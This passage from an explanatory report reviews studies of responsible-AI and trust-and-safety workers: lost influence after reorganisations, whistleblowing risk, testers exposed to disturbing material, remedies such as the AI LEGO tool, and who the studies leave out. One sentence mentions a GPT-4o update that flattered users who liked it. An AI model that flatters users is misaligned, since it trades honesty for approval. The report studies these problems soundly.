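Influence that depends on acquaintances can disappear in a reorganisation. One interviewee, James, had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Others described frequent reorganisations that could break up relationships they had spent months building. Ali and colleagues did not measure how much influence anyone lost this way, but a reviewer who can delay a launch only through a sympathetic manager has to start again when that manager leaves.

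### The personal cost

Because the work depended on individuals, they also carried much of the risk. Dave, one of the interviewees, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch and had to become a whistleblower without protection. The interviews took place before California introduced whistleblower protections for some AI employees, which might not have covered his concern.

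Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that co-workers from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. In the later survey by Olson and colleagues, women, people of colour and disabled practitioners reported ethical concerns more often than others, but they also felt more able to act on them. These findings could both be right, since a person can feel able to object and still suffer more for doing so. The samples were also very different, as Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed specialists, while Olson and colleagues paid people on an online survey platform, about a third of whom lived in Africa.

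Neither study compared the careers of people who spoke up with those of people who kept quiet. There is good evidence that staff fear the consequences of raising concerns, but much less evidence of how often they occur.

Testers had to read or watch disturbing material, but most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about gave them no formal psychological support. At one company, women gradually took over testing pornographic output, partly because managers thought they were less likely to quit.

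### What helped, and how well researchers tested it

The best-tested remedy is a web tool for explaining a technical plan to colleagues who are not engineers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight practitioners for *AI LEGO* before building the tool. Several said that planning documents were too technical or too scattered for others to follow. In the tool, a developer describes each stage of a planned AI system in a separate block. A product manager or designer then considers a question about each block, such as how the training might go wrong. In the full version, a language model also simulates people the product might affect, such as a teenager who uses a film website.

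Eighteen practitioners tried the tool in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Every team worked on three imaginary products. They used an ordinary shared document and a standard worksheet of possible harms for one, a simple version of the tool for another and the full version for the third. The product managers and designers found an average of 1.9 design flaws with the document, 3.7 with the simple version and 5.6 with the full one. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced each flaw, rated those found with the tool as more likely to cause harm but no more severe.

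This is a large improvement from a fair comparison, but the test was very different from ordinary work. The team members were strangers on separate video calls, so the test mainly measured how well a document conveys information between people. Nobody had a launch at stake, and no developer had to decide whether to fix the flaws. The information also went from developers to everyone else, while an enforcement analyst needs to get information to developers. A closer test for trust and safety would compare how many problems researchers fixed after analysts gave them real cases in two different formats.

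For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues asked three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, to play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products, then interviewed them. The game broadened the discussion, but the researchers thought it unlikely to change a real product, because the stakes were imaginary and the same people held power afterwards. It could still help staff discover which colleagues shared their worries. Such a colleague might later advise an analyst on whom to ask.

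The evidence for most other remedies is what practitioners told interviewers:

| Remedy | What practitioners reported | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a product while it is being designed | Suggestions could still shape the product (Ali and colleagues) | Whether less harm reached users |
| Presenting a harm as a quality problem | Product teams were readier to listen (Ali and colleagues) | What happens to harms that users enjoy |
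| Letting teams adapt a checklist | Teams fitted it into their normal work (Deng and colleagues) | Whether it changed decisions or became box-ticking |
| Mentoring and peer groups | Staff learned skills on the job (Deng and colleagues) | Whether the knowledge survives when people leave |
| Internal review boards | Rare, and often without clear authority (Deng and colleagues) | How a board with real authority would do |
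| Pointing to new laws | Helped staff win money and support (Deng and colleagues) | Whether the extra resources reduced harm |

Presenting a harm as a quality problem would have worked badly for the GPT-4o update, because users liked the flattery. It should work better for something like the shark problem, where a refusal is wrong and also annoys users.

Ren and colleagues give a small example of staff passing on a concern without a special tool. A company was testing an AI therapy product, and staff had arranged for human counsellors to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress, so whoever noticed the problem knew whom to call, and that person could help.

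Closer contact with developers is another possible remedy, but it may narrow what testers look for. One participant in the same study said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the faults they would expect from that training method, and become less creative. This is one person's remark, but it is consistent with the finding that neighbouring laboratories in Paris grew more alike.

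### Who is missing from these studies

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. It is hard to know how this biased the results, because the most frightened people probably stayed silent, but contented people also have little reason to talk to a researcher about obstacles. Many of the teams approached for the card game study were also reluctant to take part.

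Protecting interviewees' identities makes a study's results harder to check. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study published in November, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms because the field is so small. This precaution is sensible, but readers of studies that take it often can't tell whether similar complaints came from one company or several.

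The largest gap is in research inside the leading AI developers. Deng and colleagues call for studies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems. Most of the studies they reviewed did not focus on generative AI, and their search ended before the reorganisations and incidents of 2026. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review reports the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so the true share is unclear.

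A responsible AI reviewer often examines a product before launch and predicts who might be harmed, for example by a model that works less well for one group of people. A trust and safety analyst can often point to an actual victim or offender, which should make her concerns harder to dismiss than a prediction. But she often finds the problem only after launch, when it is hardest to fix.

The lack of authority over models and launches is the finding most likely to apply to her too, since OpenAI advertised for a senior operations analyst who can drive decisions without that authority.
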